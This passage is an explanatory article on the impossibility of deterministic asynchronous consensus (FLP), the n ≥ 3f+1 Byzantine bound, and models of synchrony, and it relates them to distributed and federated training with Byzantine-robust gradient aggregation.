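# The impossibility of asynchronous Byzantine consensus and what it implies for learning algorithms

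## What does it mean for machines to agree when messages are delayed and some machines lie?

Consensus is the problem of getting several computers, linked only by a network, to agree on one value even though some of them may fail. Databases need it to decide whether a transaction goes through, and replicated services need it to keep their copies identical. The problem grew out of aircraft control. In the 1970s NASA sponsored SIFT, a project to build a flight computer from several processors that had to act on the same sensor readings. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (Wu, Yue and colleagues, 2024) traces this history. The same problem later arose in machine learning, when training spread from one computer to many and some training methods required all of them to hold the same model.

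*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved the best-known result in the field, that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may stop. How much this matters for training depends on what "consensus" and "arbitrarily long" mean, and on how much agreement a training algorithm needs.

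### The network and its failures

A network has n machines, called nodes, and each can send messages to every other. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) describes the standard model, in which a node consists of a state and a transition rule. When messages arrive, the rule uses them and the current state to determine the new state and which messages to send. A deterministic node always does the same thing given the same state and messages. A node isn't told when the messages it sends arrive, and in the version Fischer and his co-authors studied, it also has no synchronized clock.

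A network is asynchronous if every message between working nodes eventually arrives but there is no limit on how long it takes. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time limit. Theorists model the uncertainty in an asynchronous network as an adversary called the scheduler, which chooses the order in which messages arrive and can delay any message for any finite time.

Real networks are rarely that hostile, but a protocol that works under this scheduler doesn't need a fixed bound on message delay. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, explains that any such bound is a bad guess. A protocol that allows ten minutes for every message may spend most of its time waiting. With a limit of a tenth of a second, some messages will arrive late, and the protocol can then produce wrong results if its correctness depends on the bound.

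Nodes can fail in two ways. A node that crashes stops for good without warning. A Byzantine node may do anything, including sending garbage, staying silent, or sending different messages to different nodes (equivocation). Byzantine nodes include hacked machines and those with buggy software or corrupted data. Because a Byzantine node can go silent just as a crashed node does, a protocol that tolerates Byzantine nodes also tolerates crashes, and a task that is impossible with crashes is also impossible with Byzantine nodes.

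The letter f stands for the largest number of faulty nodes that a protocol tolerates. The other h = n − f nodes are honest, meaning that they follow the protocol, but none of them knows which of the others are honest. Proofs usually assume the worst about the faulty nodes. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2020) assumes that a single adversary controls all f Byzantine nodes and the message delays, and has full knowledge of the algorithm and the data. The adversary cannot forge a message's sender, because the receiver can always check who sent it. Without that check, a single machine could impersonate the whole system.

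### Four nodes, one of them silent

Let the nodes be A, B, C and D, with f = 1. Each sends a number to all the others and will act on the numbers it receives. A has its own number and those of B and C, but nothing from D.

D may have crashed, or it may be honest and the scheduler may be delaying its message. A has received the same messages in both cases, and its state depends only on what it has received, so under any protocol it must behave the same way in both. A protocol that makes A wait for D will leave A waiting forever if D has crashed. No time-out is long enough to prove that D has crashed, because message delays have no bound. A therefore has to proceed with three numbers.

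In *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols*, Bracha and Toueg state the general rule for protocols that run in rounds. All f faulty nodes may send nothing, so a node that waits for more than n − f messages (its own included) risks waiting forever. The number it waits for, the quorum size q, is therefore at most n − f. A node will always receive that many, because the messages from all h honest nodes eventually arrive.

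If A moves on without D when D is only slow, the one faulty node may be B or C, whose number A has already counted. Only two of A's three numbers are then guaranteed to be honest. In general, n − f messages include at least n − 2f honest ones. Different nodes may also proceed with different sets. For example, A may count A, B and C while D counts B, C and D. These sets share B and C, at most one of which is Byzantine, so at least one honest node contributed to both. The same holds whenever n is at least 3f + 1, because any two quorums of n − f nodes then share at least f + 1 nodes. With three nodes and f = 1, this fails because two quorums of two nodes may share only one node, which may be Byzantine.

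Lying machines can prevent agreement even when every message arrives on time. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave Byzantine faults their name with a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants. One lieutenant receives the order "attack", but the other reports that the order was "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the other is lying or the commander sent them different orders. If the generals cannot sign their messages, agreement can be guaranteed only if more than two thirds of them are loyal.

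Four generals can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. A treacherous commander who sends three different orders cannot make the lieutenants disagree, because they all end up with the same three values and apply the same rule to them. But "The Byzantine Generals Problem" explicitly assumes that a general can detect when a message is missing, and the general then substitutes a default order. In an asynchronous network, a general cannot distinguish a missing message from a late one, so it cannot tell when to use the default.

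### The three conditions

In a consensus protocol every node starts with an input and at some point decides, which means that it outputs a value it can never take back. Nayak and Abraham (2019), in *What is Consensus?*, ask for three things:

- Agreement: no two honest nodes decide on different values.
- Validity: if all honest nodes start with the same value x, they decide x.
- Termination: every honest node eventually decides.

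Agreement and validity are safety properties, which means that nothing bad ever happens. If a protocol violates one of them, it does so at a definite moment. Termination is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. We can never establish a violation of termination from a finite record, because the decision might still come in the next step. Aspnes gives the example of an email that must eventually be either delivered or returned. Its sender can wait for decades without the property having failed.

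Any two of the three conditions are trivial to satisfy, but satisfying all three together is difficult. If every node immediately outputs its own input, the protocol satisfies validity and termination. If every node always outputs 0, it satisfies agreement and termination. If no node ever outputs anything, it satisfies agreement and validity.

Validity is also a weak guarantee for training, because it applies only if all honest nodes start with the same value. Nodes that compute on different data almost never do, so the definition allows them to agree on a value that a Byzantine node made up. Some versions, such as the one in Krzyzanowski's (2026) lecture notes, *Consensus and Replicated State Machines*, instead require that some node proposed the decided value. That is sensible when nodes only crash, but a Byzantine node can propose a value it made up.

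### Training on many machines

A machine-learning model is, for present purposes, a list θ of d numbers, its parameters. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the model does on the data, averaged over examples. Its gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters a little the opposite way, again and again. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples instead:

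$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma_t \, g_t$$

Here g is the estimate and γ is the step size. The variance of the noise in the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size.

Training is usually spread over many machines by using one server and many workers. In each round, the server sends the parameters θ to the workers, each worker computes a gradient on its own share of the data, and the server averages the gradients and uses the result to update θ. In federated averaging, a variant for data that must stay on the workers' machines, each worker takes many steps locally and sends back only the total change in its parameters. With either method, training stops if the server crashes, as *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) points out.

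Nodes can also train a model without a server. Each node keeps its own copy of the model, sends its gradients or parameters to the others, and combines what it receives. Each node has its own data and therefore its own loss, and the aim is a model with a low average loss across the honest nodes. Only the combining step keeps the copies close to each other. If they drift apart, a gradient computed by one node can be irrelevant to another, because a neural network's loss has many valleys and the two nodes' parameters may lie in different ones.

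### One false number among three

Suppose the model has a single parameter and a server has three workers. Two are honest and send the gradients 0.9 and 1.1. The third is Byzantine and sends −100, so the average is about −32.7. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter goes up by about 3.27, whereas the honest average would have moved it down by 0.1.

The Byzantine worker can turn the average into any number U by sending 3U − 2. To make the average −1, which exactly reverses the honest step, it sends −5, so it does not need an extreme value like −100 that might be easy to spot. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine worker that knows the other gradients can set the result to any vector. The proof covers vectors of any dimension and every weighted sum in which no weight is zero.

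The median of −100, 0.9 and 1.1 is 0.9. Whatever the third worker sends, the median stays between 0.9 and 1.1. For any n greater than 2f, the median stays within the range of the honest values, because there are too few Byzantine values to push the middle of the sorted list past all the honest ones. Rules that resist Byzantine values in this way are called robust aggregation rules. Those for vectors include the median of each coordinate, the trimmed mean (drop the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and average the rest) and Blanchard's rule, Krum, which picks the vector closest to its nearest neighbours.

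None of these rules recovers the honest average exactly. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) measures a rule by a constant κ such that the squared error of its output is at most κ times the honest vectors' mean squared distance from their average. No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). With one Byzantine worker among three, this lower bound is 1. The median achieves it, since it misses the honest average of 1.0 by at most 0.1, and each honest gradient is also 0.1 from that average. An attacker can cause a larger error when the honest gradients differ more.

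Without the server, the four nodes again each wait for three numbers, including their own. A, B and C are honest and hold 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, while D is Byzantine. A receives 1.0 from B and −100 from D, so its median is 0.9. C also receives 1.0 from B, but D sends it +100, so its median is 1.1. Both medians lie within the honest range, but they differ.

### Where training would call consensus

El-Mhamdi and his co-authors argue that learning can tolerate such a gap as long as it stays small. Some applications cannot tolerate even a small gap. Li, Bhujel and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions*, consider groups of autonomous machines that watch the same target and must not classify it differently. An algorithm that requires identical models has to close the gap with consensus, which it can do at several points.

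A distributed learning system can have its nodes agree on the next model or the next update. Each node proposes a vector and the protocol selects one. Blanchard and colleagues object that the nodes cannot check whether the selected vector was computed from real data. Validity does not help, because it restricts the outcome only when all honest nodes propose the same vector, and here their proposals all differ. The nodes could instead agree on a batch of data and each compute the same gradient from it, but then every node repeats the whole computation and there is no point in distributing it.

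A second option is to agree on which gradients to use. In the system of Li and colleagues, every node trains on the common model and broadcasts its update, and a consensus protocol then gives all honest nodes the same set of at least n − f updates. Each honest node applies the same deterministic aggregation rule to that set and gets an identical new model. Consensus makes the inputs equal, and the aggregation rule has to deal with false ones among them. They tested this on networks of 4 to 13 nodes. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) uses several servers in place of one. If each client sent its data to all of them, the servers would need consensus on what they had received. The system avoids this by routing each group of clients through a single server and reshuffling the groups every round.

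The last thing the machines might need to agree on is the order of updates. The standard protection against a server crash is state machine replication, in which several copies of the server start from the same state and apply the same operations in the same order, using consensus to decide which operation comes next. The order doesn't matter if the servers simply sum the gradients, but it does if the step size shrinks over time. Suppose the gradients 1 and 4 arrive while the step size falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A server that applies the 1 first lowers its parameter by 1.5, while a server that applies the 4 first lowers it by 2.25. The two servers then send their workers different models.

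## Why can no deterministic protocol guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network?

Servers that must apply updates in the same order need a consensus protocol. Designers of distributed databases also needed one in the early 1980s, because all the machines that work on a transaction must agree on whether to keep or discard its results. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) recalls that in 1982 she, Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson tried both to find an algorithm for asynchronous networks and to prove that none exists, and they found the proof. Some leading researchers couldn't quite believe the result and had to go through it several times.

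### The theorem

Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic protocol solves consensus in an asynchronous network of two or more nodes if one of them may crash.

Most of the proof's assumptions make consensus easier, which makes the impossibility result stronger. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once. Nodes have unlimited memory. A node can send the same message to all the others in a single step, so a crash cannot leave a broadcast partly sent. At most one node crashes, and no node sends false messages.

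The task is also easier than full consensus. Every input is 0 or 1, only one node has to decide eventually, and no two nodes may decide differently. Instead of validity, the theorem only requires that nodes decide 0 in at least one run and 1 in at least one other, which excludes a protocol that always outputs 0. Any protocol that satisfied the usual agreement, validity and termination conditions would also solve this easier task, so the theorem rules it out too.

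Timing is the only obstacle for the protocol. Messages can take arbitrarily long and arrive in any order, nodes can be arbitrarily slow, and no node can detect that another has crashed.

### Configurations and bivalence

A configuration consists of the state of every node and all messages in transit at a given moment. In one step, a node receives a pending message and reacts as the protocol prescribes. Because the nodes are deterministic, the only thing that can vary is which message arrives next, which the scheduler chooses. Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains*, pictures the configurations as points and the deliveries as arrows between them, so a run of the protocol is a path along the arrows.

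A configuration is bivalent if one continuation leads some node to decide 0 and another leads some node to decide 1. It is 0-valent if 0 is the only decision still possible, and 1-valent if 1 is. A 0-valent configuration can never lead to a bivalent one, because any decision reachable from the later configuration is also reachable from the earlier one. Once a node has decided 0, the configuration is 0-valent, since agreement forbids any other decision.

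A run in which some node decides must therefore leave the bivalent configurations at some point. The proof assumes that a protocol always reaches a decision despite one possible crash, and then constructs a run that never leaves them. It relies on two properties of the system:

- Steps at different nodes commute. If A receives one message and B another, the resulting configuration is the same whichever step comes first.
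- The other nodes can always decide without any given node p. If p has crashed, they will never receive anything more from it, and the protocol must still finish.

### Some starting configuration is bivalent

Take three nodes A, B and C, and write their inputs as a string, so that 100 means that A starts with 1 and the others with 0. Change the inputs from 0 to 1 one node at a time:

000 → 100 → 110 → 111

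By validity, 000 is 0-valent and 111 is 1-valent. Suppose no starting configuration is bivalent. Then somewhere in the chain a 0-valent configuration is immediately followed by a 1-valent one. Let these be 100 and 110, which differ only in B's input.

Suppose the scheduler keeps B inactive from the start. A and C must eventually decide, because B may have crashed. They have the same inputs in both configurations and receive nothing from B, so under the same order of deliveries they make the same decision in both. If they decide 1, then 100 can lead to 1 and isn't 0-valent. If they decide 0, then 110 can lead to 0 and isn't 1-valent. Both cases are contradictions, so at least one starting configuration is bivalent.

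The argument holds even if B never crashes, because A and C decide after finitely many steps and the scheduler can let B start after that. The same argument works for n nodes, with a chain of n + 1 configurations. It also works under the weaker condition that Fischer and his co-authors used in place of validity, because a chain of single-input changes connects any two sets of inputs.

### Delivering a message without settling the outcome

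An asynchronous network must eventually deliver every message, so the scheduler cannot prevent a decision by withholding messages forever. The proof must therefore show that, from any bivalent configuration S and for any pending message m, the scheduler can deliver m, possibly after some other messages, and reach another bivalent configuration.

Suppose this is false for some S and m. Then delivering m always settles the outcome, however many other messages arrive first. Say that delivering m immediately makes the outcome 0 (the other case is symmetric). Because S is bivalent, some sequence of deliveries leads from S to a decision of 1. Consider the state just before that sequence delivers m, or its final state if it never does. Delivering m in that state must make the outcome 1, because either a node has already decided 1 or delivering m is the next step toward that decision.

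So delivering m makes the outcome 0 at the start of this path and 1 at its end. Somewhere on the path there are two consecutive configurations, X and Y, where this changes. A single delivery, of some other message m′, leads from X to Y. Starting from X, the order of two messages therefore determines the outcome:

- m first gives a 0-valent configuration.
- m′ first and then m gives a 1-valent configuration.

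If m and m′ go to different nodes, the two steps commute, so delivering m and then m′ leads to the same configuration as delivering m′ and then m. That configuration would have to be both 0-valent and 1-valent, which is impossible.

If both messages go to the same node p, the order can change p's state, but only p can tell the others about it. Starting from X, let the scheduler keep p inactive until the others decide. They must do so after finitely many steps, because p may have crashed. Call their decision v and the configuration they reach Z. The scheduler now lets p resume, and there are two ways to continue:

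- It delivers m to p. Since p's step commutes with everything the others did, the result is the same as if p had received m at X and the others had acted afterwards. That configuration is 0-valent, so v must be 0.
- It delivers m′ and then m to p. By the same reasoning, the resulting configuration is 1-valent, so v must be 1.

The others had already decided v at Z and cannot change their decision, so v cannot be both values, and this contradiction proves the claim. In Lynch's summary, the decision would have to depend on which of two messages reached one particular node first, and if that node failed, the rest of the system could not find out which came first.

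### The run that never ends

The scheduler starts from a bivalent configuration and puts the nodes in a queue. It delivers the oldest pending message for the node at the front in the way just described, possibly after some other messages, so that the resulting configuration is again bivalent. If there is no message for that node, the node takes a step without one, and the same argument applies. The node then goes to the back of the queue, and the scheduler repeats this with the next one. Every node takes infinitely many steps and every message arrives, but no node ever decides.

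No node crashes in this run. The possibility of a crash matters only because it forces the protocol to be able to finish no matter which single node is missing, and the scheduler exploits that ability.

Such a run is easy to follow in a protocol that Bracha and Toueg designed for crash faults. In a network of three nodes with f = 1, each node holds a bit and a count, which starts at 1. In every round, it sends both to all nodes and waits for two messages, one of which may be its own. A message with a count of 2 is a witness for its bit. A node that receives a witness adopts the witness's bit. Otherwise it adopts the bit in both messages, or 0 if they differ. Its new count is the number of those two messages that contain the adopted bit. A node decides on a bit once it receives two witnesses for it in one round. It ignores messages from earlier rounds.

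Nodes A, B and C start with bits 1, 1 and 0. The scheduler always lets A and C each receive their own message and B's in time. It lets B receive its own message and one other, which alternates between C's and A's. The table gives each node's bit, with its count in brackets.

| | Other message B receives in time | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (1) |
| After round 1 | from C | 1 (2) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
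| After round 2 | from A | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (2) |
| After round 3 | from C | 1 (2) | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |

After round 3 the nodes are back where they were after round 1, so the scheduler can repeat the last two rounds forever. No round has more than one witness, so no node decides. Messages that miss their round still arrive, one round late. The outcome depends on the order in which two messages reach B. If C's message had arrived before A's in round 2, B and C would both have held 0 with a count of 2. Any two messages in the next round would then have included a witness for 0, and all three nodes would later have decided 0.

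### Byzantine nodes and replicated servers

The theorem covers Byzantine faults too, because a Byzantine node can act as if it had crashed. Roughgarden also proves the Byzantine version directly, using a Byzantine node's ability to lie to derive the contradictions. If the outcome depended on B's input, a Byzantine B could act as if it had the other input. If the outcome depended on the order in which p received two messages, a Byzantine p could act as if they had arrived in the opposite order. Digital signatures don't remove the impossibility, since the proof for crashes involves no forged or contradictory messages.

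The result also applies to state machine replication. If a deterministic protocol could guarantee a common order of operations despite one crash, each node could submit its input as an operation, and all nodes could decide the first input in that order. That would solve consensus, so no such protocol exists. Servers that order gradient updates this way are subject to the same limit as nodes that vote on a single bit.

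### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that every such protocol has at least one endless run, but not how often one occurs. In the example with three nodes, the scheduler had to choose the right message for B in every round, forever. Bracha and Toueg proved that their protocol decides with probability 1 if the order of messages is random in a suitable sense. A randomised protocol that guarantees agreement and validity still has endless runs, as Roughgarden points out, but their probability can be zero.

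Under the theorem, a protocol can still guarantee agreement and validity in every run, but it cannot also guarantee termination. Such a protocol may sometimes wait, but it never produces two different decisions. Fischer and his co-authors connected this with what database designers had already suspected, that every asynchronous commit protocol has a "window of vulnerability" when one slow machine can make all the others wait indefinitely. They wrote that their result does not mean such problems are unsolvable in practice. In their view, it showed the need for more realistic models of timing and for weaker requirements, such as termination with probability 1.

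They also showed that a deterministic protocol can solve consensus when some nodes are dead from the start, as long as a majority are alive and none dies later. Every live node announces itself and waits until it has heard from enough others to make up a majority, counting itself. It then sends out its input and the list of nodes it heard from, and waits for the same information from every node on its own list, every node on their lists, and so on. The wait ends because a node that has announced itself will stay alive. From the lists, all nodes can identify the same core group, whose members received no announcements from outside it, directly or through others. There is only one such group, because it contains a majority. The nodes then apply a fixed rule to the group's inputs. The protocol fails if a node can announce itself and then crash, since the others may wait forever for its list.

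### The separate bound n ≥ 3f + 1

Consensus in an asynchronous network with f Byzantine nodes also requires a total of n ≥ 3f + 1 nodes. This bound is proved separately from the theorem of Fischer and his co-authors, and it applies to randomized protocols too. The theorem holds for any number of nodes, so adding honest nodes doesn't let a deterministic protocol guarantee consensus if one of them may crash.

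Bracha and Toueg gave a partition argument for broadcast, the task in which one node sends a value to all the others. It carries over to consensus. Suppose that n = 3f and divide the nodes into three groups A, B and C of f nodes each. Consider three runs:

1. C is Byzantine and silent. All nodes in A and B start with 0, so by validity they decide 0.
2. B is Byzantine and silent. All nodes in A and C start with 1, so they decide 1.
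3. A is Byzantine. The nodes in B start with 0 and those in C with 1, and the scheduler delays all messages between B and C. The nodes in A behave towards B as they did in run 1 and towards C as they did in run 2.

In run 3, the nodes in B receive exactly what they received in run 1, so they decide 0. The nodes in C receive exactly what they received in run 2, so they decide 1. Both groups are honest, and they disagree. If n is less than 3f, the same argument works with smaller groups.

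Random choices don't help, because the nodes in A can make separate random choices for each of their two roles. If the protocol terminates with probability 1, then after enough steps B has decided 0 with a probability of at least 99 percent, and C has decided 1 with a probability of at least 99 percent. Delaying the messages between B and C for that long makes the two groups disagree with a probability of at least 98 percent. Signatures don't help either, because the nodes in A sign only their own messages. In synchronous networks, however, Roughgarden notes that consensus with signatures is possible as long as fewer than half of the nodes are Byzantine.

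Bracha and Toueg also showed that 3f + 1 nodes are enough for a protocol that decides with probability 1 when the message order is suitably random. The corresponding minimum for crashes is 2f + 1. With only 2f nodes, each half must be able to decide without the other, and the scheduler can delay all messages between them.

Without signatures, the same bound applies to the Byzantine generals, whose messages arrive on time, so it isn't a consequence of unbounded delays. Lynch describes a proof she found with Fischer and Michael Merritt. They assumed that three nodes A, B and C could reach consensus even if one of them was Byzantine, and connected two copies of each in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A, B, C. The first three start with 0 and the others with 1. To any two neighbours in the ring, the other four look like a single Byzantine node in the system of three, so that system's guarantees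 apply to the pair. Two neighbours that both start with 0 must therefore decide 0, and two that both start with 1 must decide 1. The first C decides 0 because it is next to the first B, and the second A decides 1 because it is next to the second B. But this C and A are also neighbours, so they must agree, which contradicts the assumption. Lynch and her co-authors used the same construction for four other problems, including approximate agreement, in which nodes only have to reach similar values. The bound therefore still applies when training needs only similar models instead of identical ones.

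### Later proofs

Hagen Völzer published a shorter proof in 2004. For each node p, he considered which decisions the other nodes can still reach while p stays silent. A configuration is uniform if they can reach only one decision and it is the same for every p, and non-uniform otherwise. From any non-uniform configuration, and for any p, the scheduler can reach one where the others could decide either 0 or 1 without p. It can then deliver p's pending message and keep both decisions possible, because a step by p never removes a decision that the others could reach without it. The proof therefore does not have to treat messages to the same node and messages to different nodes separately.

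In *A constructive proof for FLP*, Bisping, Brodmann and colleagues (2026) checked Völzer's argument with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They had to fill some gaps. For example, Völzer had written that a configuration in which some node has decided is uniform by definition, but this also requires agreement and a form of termination. They also proved that the endless run delivers every message it should. The theorem therefore no longer depends on readers to have caught every error in a short but subtle proof.

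Robert Constable gave a constructive version of the impossibility proof in 2011. Gafni and Losa explain in *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20* (2023) that one can extract an algorithm from his proof that takes a suitable consensus protocol and computes an endless run of that protocol. Their own proof is constructive in the same sense and moves the problem to a network with no delays.

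In that network, which Nicola Santoro and Peter Widmayer studied in 1989, all nodes work in synchronized rounds and none ever crashes, but in each round an adversary may pick one node and delete some or all of the messages it sends. An asynchronous consensus protocol could run on this network if, in every round, each node resent all the messages it had sent or received so far. A message would then eventually reach everyone unless the adversary silenced its sender forever, and the protocol would treat such a sender as crashed. So if consensus is impossible in the synchronous network, it is also impossible in the asynchronous one. Gafni and Losa also show how to simulate the synchronous network on the asynchronous one when there are more than two nodes, which makes the two networks equivalent for consensus.

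The impossibility proof for the synchronous network uses p-dependent configurations, in which the decision without further losses differs from the decision when the adversary deletes all of node p's messages from then on. No node can have decided in such a configuration, because both decisions are still possible. As before, changing the inputs one node at a time gives two starting configurations that differ only in one node's input but lead to different decisions when no messages are lost. If the adversary deletes all of that node's messages, both lead to the same decision, so at least one of them is p-dependent, where p is that node.

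Suppose that in a p-dependent configuration, silencing p leads to 0 and losing no messages leads to 1. The adversary deletes all of p's messages for one round. If the decision without further losses is still 1, the new configuration is p-dependent. If it is now 0, suppose the adversary instead lets p's messages for that round reach one receiver, then two, and so on. The decision is 1 when they reach every receiver, so it must switch from 0 to 1 when some receiver q is added. The configurations just before and after the switch differ only in q's state, and one of them must be q-dependent. The adversary chooses that one and repeats the argument in the next round.

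The chain requires every step from losing none of p's messages to losing all n − 1. If the adversary can delete at most n − 2 messages per round, a protocol by Santoro and Widmayer solves consensus. Even perfect timing does not guarantee consensus if a different node can drop out of communication in every round.

*On the Decidability of Distributed Tasks with Output Sets under Asynchrony* (Albouy, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2026) generalised the theorem to a whole class of tasks and to any reliable asynchronous means of communication, including shared memory. The paper describes a task only by the sets of distinct values that its runs may produce, and ignores the inputs. Each permitted set is a point in a graph, and two points are connected if one set contains the other. A task is solvable with one or more crashes exactly if this graph is connected. For consensus on a bit, the permitted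 sets are {0} and {1}. Neither contains the other, so the task is unsolvable. If the nodes may also split between 0 and 1, the set {0, 1} connects the two points and the task becomes solvable. Because the rule ignores inputs, it doesn't guarantee that the outputs are related to them, which a learning algorithm would also need.

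## Which assumptions about delays and message order make consensus possible?

The scheduler in the impossibility proof can pause nodes, delay messages and change their order. In *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (1987), Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer asked which of these powers the proof needs. They found that it doesn't need the power to pause nodes, because one possible crash makes consensus impossible even if all nodes work in lockstep. But if the scheduler loses either of the other two powers, and the rest of the model stays as Fischer and his co-authors defined it, a deterministic protocol can reach consensus despite any number of crashes.

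### Five features of a system

In the original model, a node can receive a message and send replies to all the others in a single step. This matters too, so Dolev and his co-authors considered five features, each of which can be favourable or unfavourable. The favourable settings are:

- Node speed: while one node takes a certain fixed number of steps, every other working node takes at least one.
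- Delay: every message arrives within a known time Δ.
- Message order: each node receives its messages in the order of sending, as measured by an outside clock, even if they come from different senders.
- Broadcast: a node can send to all nodes in one step, not just to one.
- Atomic receive-and-send: a node can receive and send in the same step, so it cannot stall between the two.

This gives 32 combinations. Four of them are minimal, meaning that they permit consensus despite any number of crashes but would not if they lost any one of their favourable features. Features not listed in a row of the table are unfavourable.

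| Favourable features | How the nodes reach consensus | If one of these features is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Node speed, delay | Time-outs reveal every crash | No protocol tolerates one crash |
| Node speed, message order | Nodes detect crashes by counting messages | No protocol tolerates one crash |
| Broadcast, message order | Every node adopts the first value it receives | No protocol tolerates one crash |
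| Delay, broadcast, atomic receive-and-send | Nodes wait until no new values arrive | Without broadcast, a protocol can tolerate one crash but not two; without either of the others, not even one |

The third combination has the simplest protocol. Every node broadcasts its input and decides on the first value it receives, which may be its own. All nodes receive the broadcasts in the same order, so they all decide on the same value. This order can differ from the order in which the messages were sent. The protocol needs no time-outs, and messages can take arbitrarily long.

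Without broadcast, this protocol fails. Suppose A and D each send their value to B and C, one recipient at a time. A sends to B, then D sends to C, then D sends to B, then A sends to C. B receives A's value first and C receives D's value first, even though both received their messages in the order they were sent. Dolev and colleagues proved that no other deterministic protocol can solve consensus in this setting if one node may crash.

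In the second combination, a node can use messages to itself as a clock. The other nodes keep sending it messages to show that they are alive. If the node receives enough of its own messages in a row without one from another node, B, then B must have crashed, however long the messages took to arrive.

In the fourth combination, message delays are bounded, but nodes can be arbitrarily slow. A node broadcasts its input and waits until it has taken 2Δ steps without receiving a new value. It then decides on the common value, or on 0 if the values differ, and broadcasts its decision. Any node still waiting adopts that decision. The model measures time in ticks and allows at most one step per tick, so 2Δ steps last at least 2Δ ticks, and a slow node only waits longer than necessary. If a node could pause between its last check for messages and the broadcast of its decision, another node could meanwhile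 receive an additional value and decide differently.

As a rule of thumb for all 32 cases, Dolev and his co-authors suggest that consensus is impossible with f crashes if those crashes can hide an event, or the order of several events, from the remaining nodes. In the bivalence proof, the outcome depended on which of two messages reached one node first, and a crash of that node hid the order. With bounded delays and broadcast, the node's reaction reaches everyone within a known time, so the scheduler cannot hide it. Without broadcast, the reaction reaches only one other node. The scheduler can then hide it by crashing both nodes, so a protocol can tolerate one crash but not two.

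### Which kinds of order a network can build for itself

Consensus would be easy if all processes received messages in the same order, but guaranteeing that order is as hard as reaching consensus. The two other common kinds of message ordering don't remove the impossibility.

First-in-first-out (FIFO) order means that a node receives each sender's messages in the order they were sent. To achieve this, senders number their messages, and a receiver that gets number 5 before number 4 holds number 5 until number 4 arrives.

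Causal order extends this across senders. If B broadcasts a message after receiving one from A, no node may receive B's message before A's. Each broadcast lists how many messages its sender had already received from each node, and the receiver holds the broadcast until it has received at least as many from each.

Both methods work in an asynchronous network because the missing messages eventually arrive. A consensus protocol that relied on FIFO or causal order could therefore run on any asynchronous network once the nodes added the counters, but the theorem rules out such a protocol. Neither order restricts messages that A and D send independently, so B and C may still receive them in opposite orders.

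Total-order broadcast, also called atomic broadcast, ensures that all working nodes deliver the same messages in the same order. A node delivers a message by passing it to the application, which may happen long after the message arrives. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg showed that total-order broadcast is equivalent to consensus when nodes can crash. They showed how to use a solver for either problem to solve the other.

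Consensus from total order works as it did with replicated servers: all nodes decide the first input in the common order. The other direction uses one consensus instance after another:

1. A node that wants to broadcast a message sends it to all the others, which pass it on so that either every working node receives it or none does.
2. Each node proposes the set of messages it has received but not yet delivered.
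3. The nodes use consensus to choose one of the proposed sets.
4. Each node delivers the messages in that set, except those it has already delivered, in a fixed order such as alphabetical order.
5. The nodes repeat this with the next consensus instance for the messages that remain.

Neither construction uses a clock or a bound on delays, so the impossibility of consensus also applies to total order. A system that offers a total order must rely on something else, such as time-outs, random choices, or a single machine that numbers all the messages and must not fail.

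A total order among only some of the nodes protects against a limited number of crashes. If a node can send to k nodes in one step, and those k nodes always receive such messages in the same order, they can all adopt the first value they receive and send it to the other nodes. If at most k − 1 nodes crash, at least one of the k nodes survives. Dolev and his co-authors proved that a guaranteed common order at only k − 1 nodes is not enough to tolerate k − 1 crashes.

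Byzantine nodes complicate both directions. Even with a total order, the first value may come from a Byzantine node, and deciding on it would violate validity if all honest nodes started with a different value. The nodes can instead wait for the first 2f + 1 values from different senders and take the majority, since at most f of these come from Byzantine nodes. This requires 2f + 1 honest nodes, so n ≥ 3f + 1. It also requires that a Byzantine node cannot send a value to some nodes and withhold it from others.

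In the reverse direction, honest nodes usually propose different sets of messages, so the standard validity condition does not stop them from choosing a set that a Byzantine node made up. Chandra and Toueg state that the two problems are also equivalent under Byzantine faults, but the reduction is more complex and they omit it. In *On the Reduction of Atomic Broadcast to Consensus with Byzantine Faults*, Milosevic, Hutle and Schiper examined definitions of Byzantine consensus that differ only in their validity condition and identified those that are equivalent to atomic broadcast.

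### Bounds that are unknown or hold only later

Assuming a known limit on every delay is strong, but assuming no limit is too weak to make consensus possible. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer introduced two assumptions between these extremes. In the first, a bound Δ on delays exists, but the protocol's designer does not know it. In the second, the designer knows Δ, but it holds only after an unknown time called the global stabilization time (GST). Before GST, messages may be arbitrarily late or lost.

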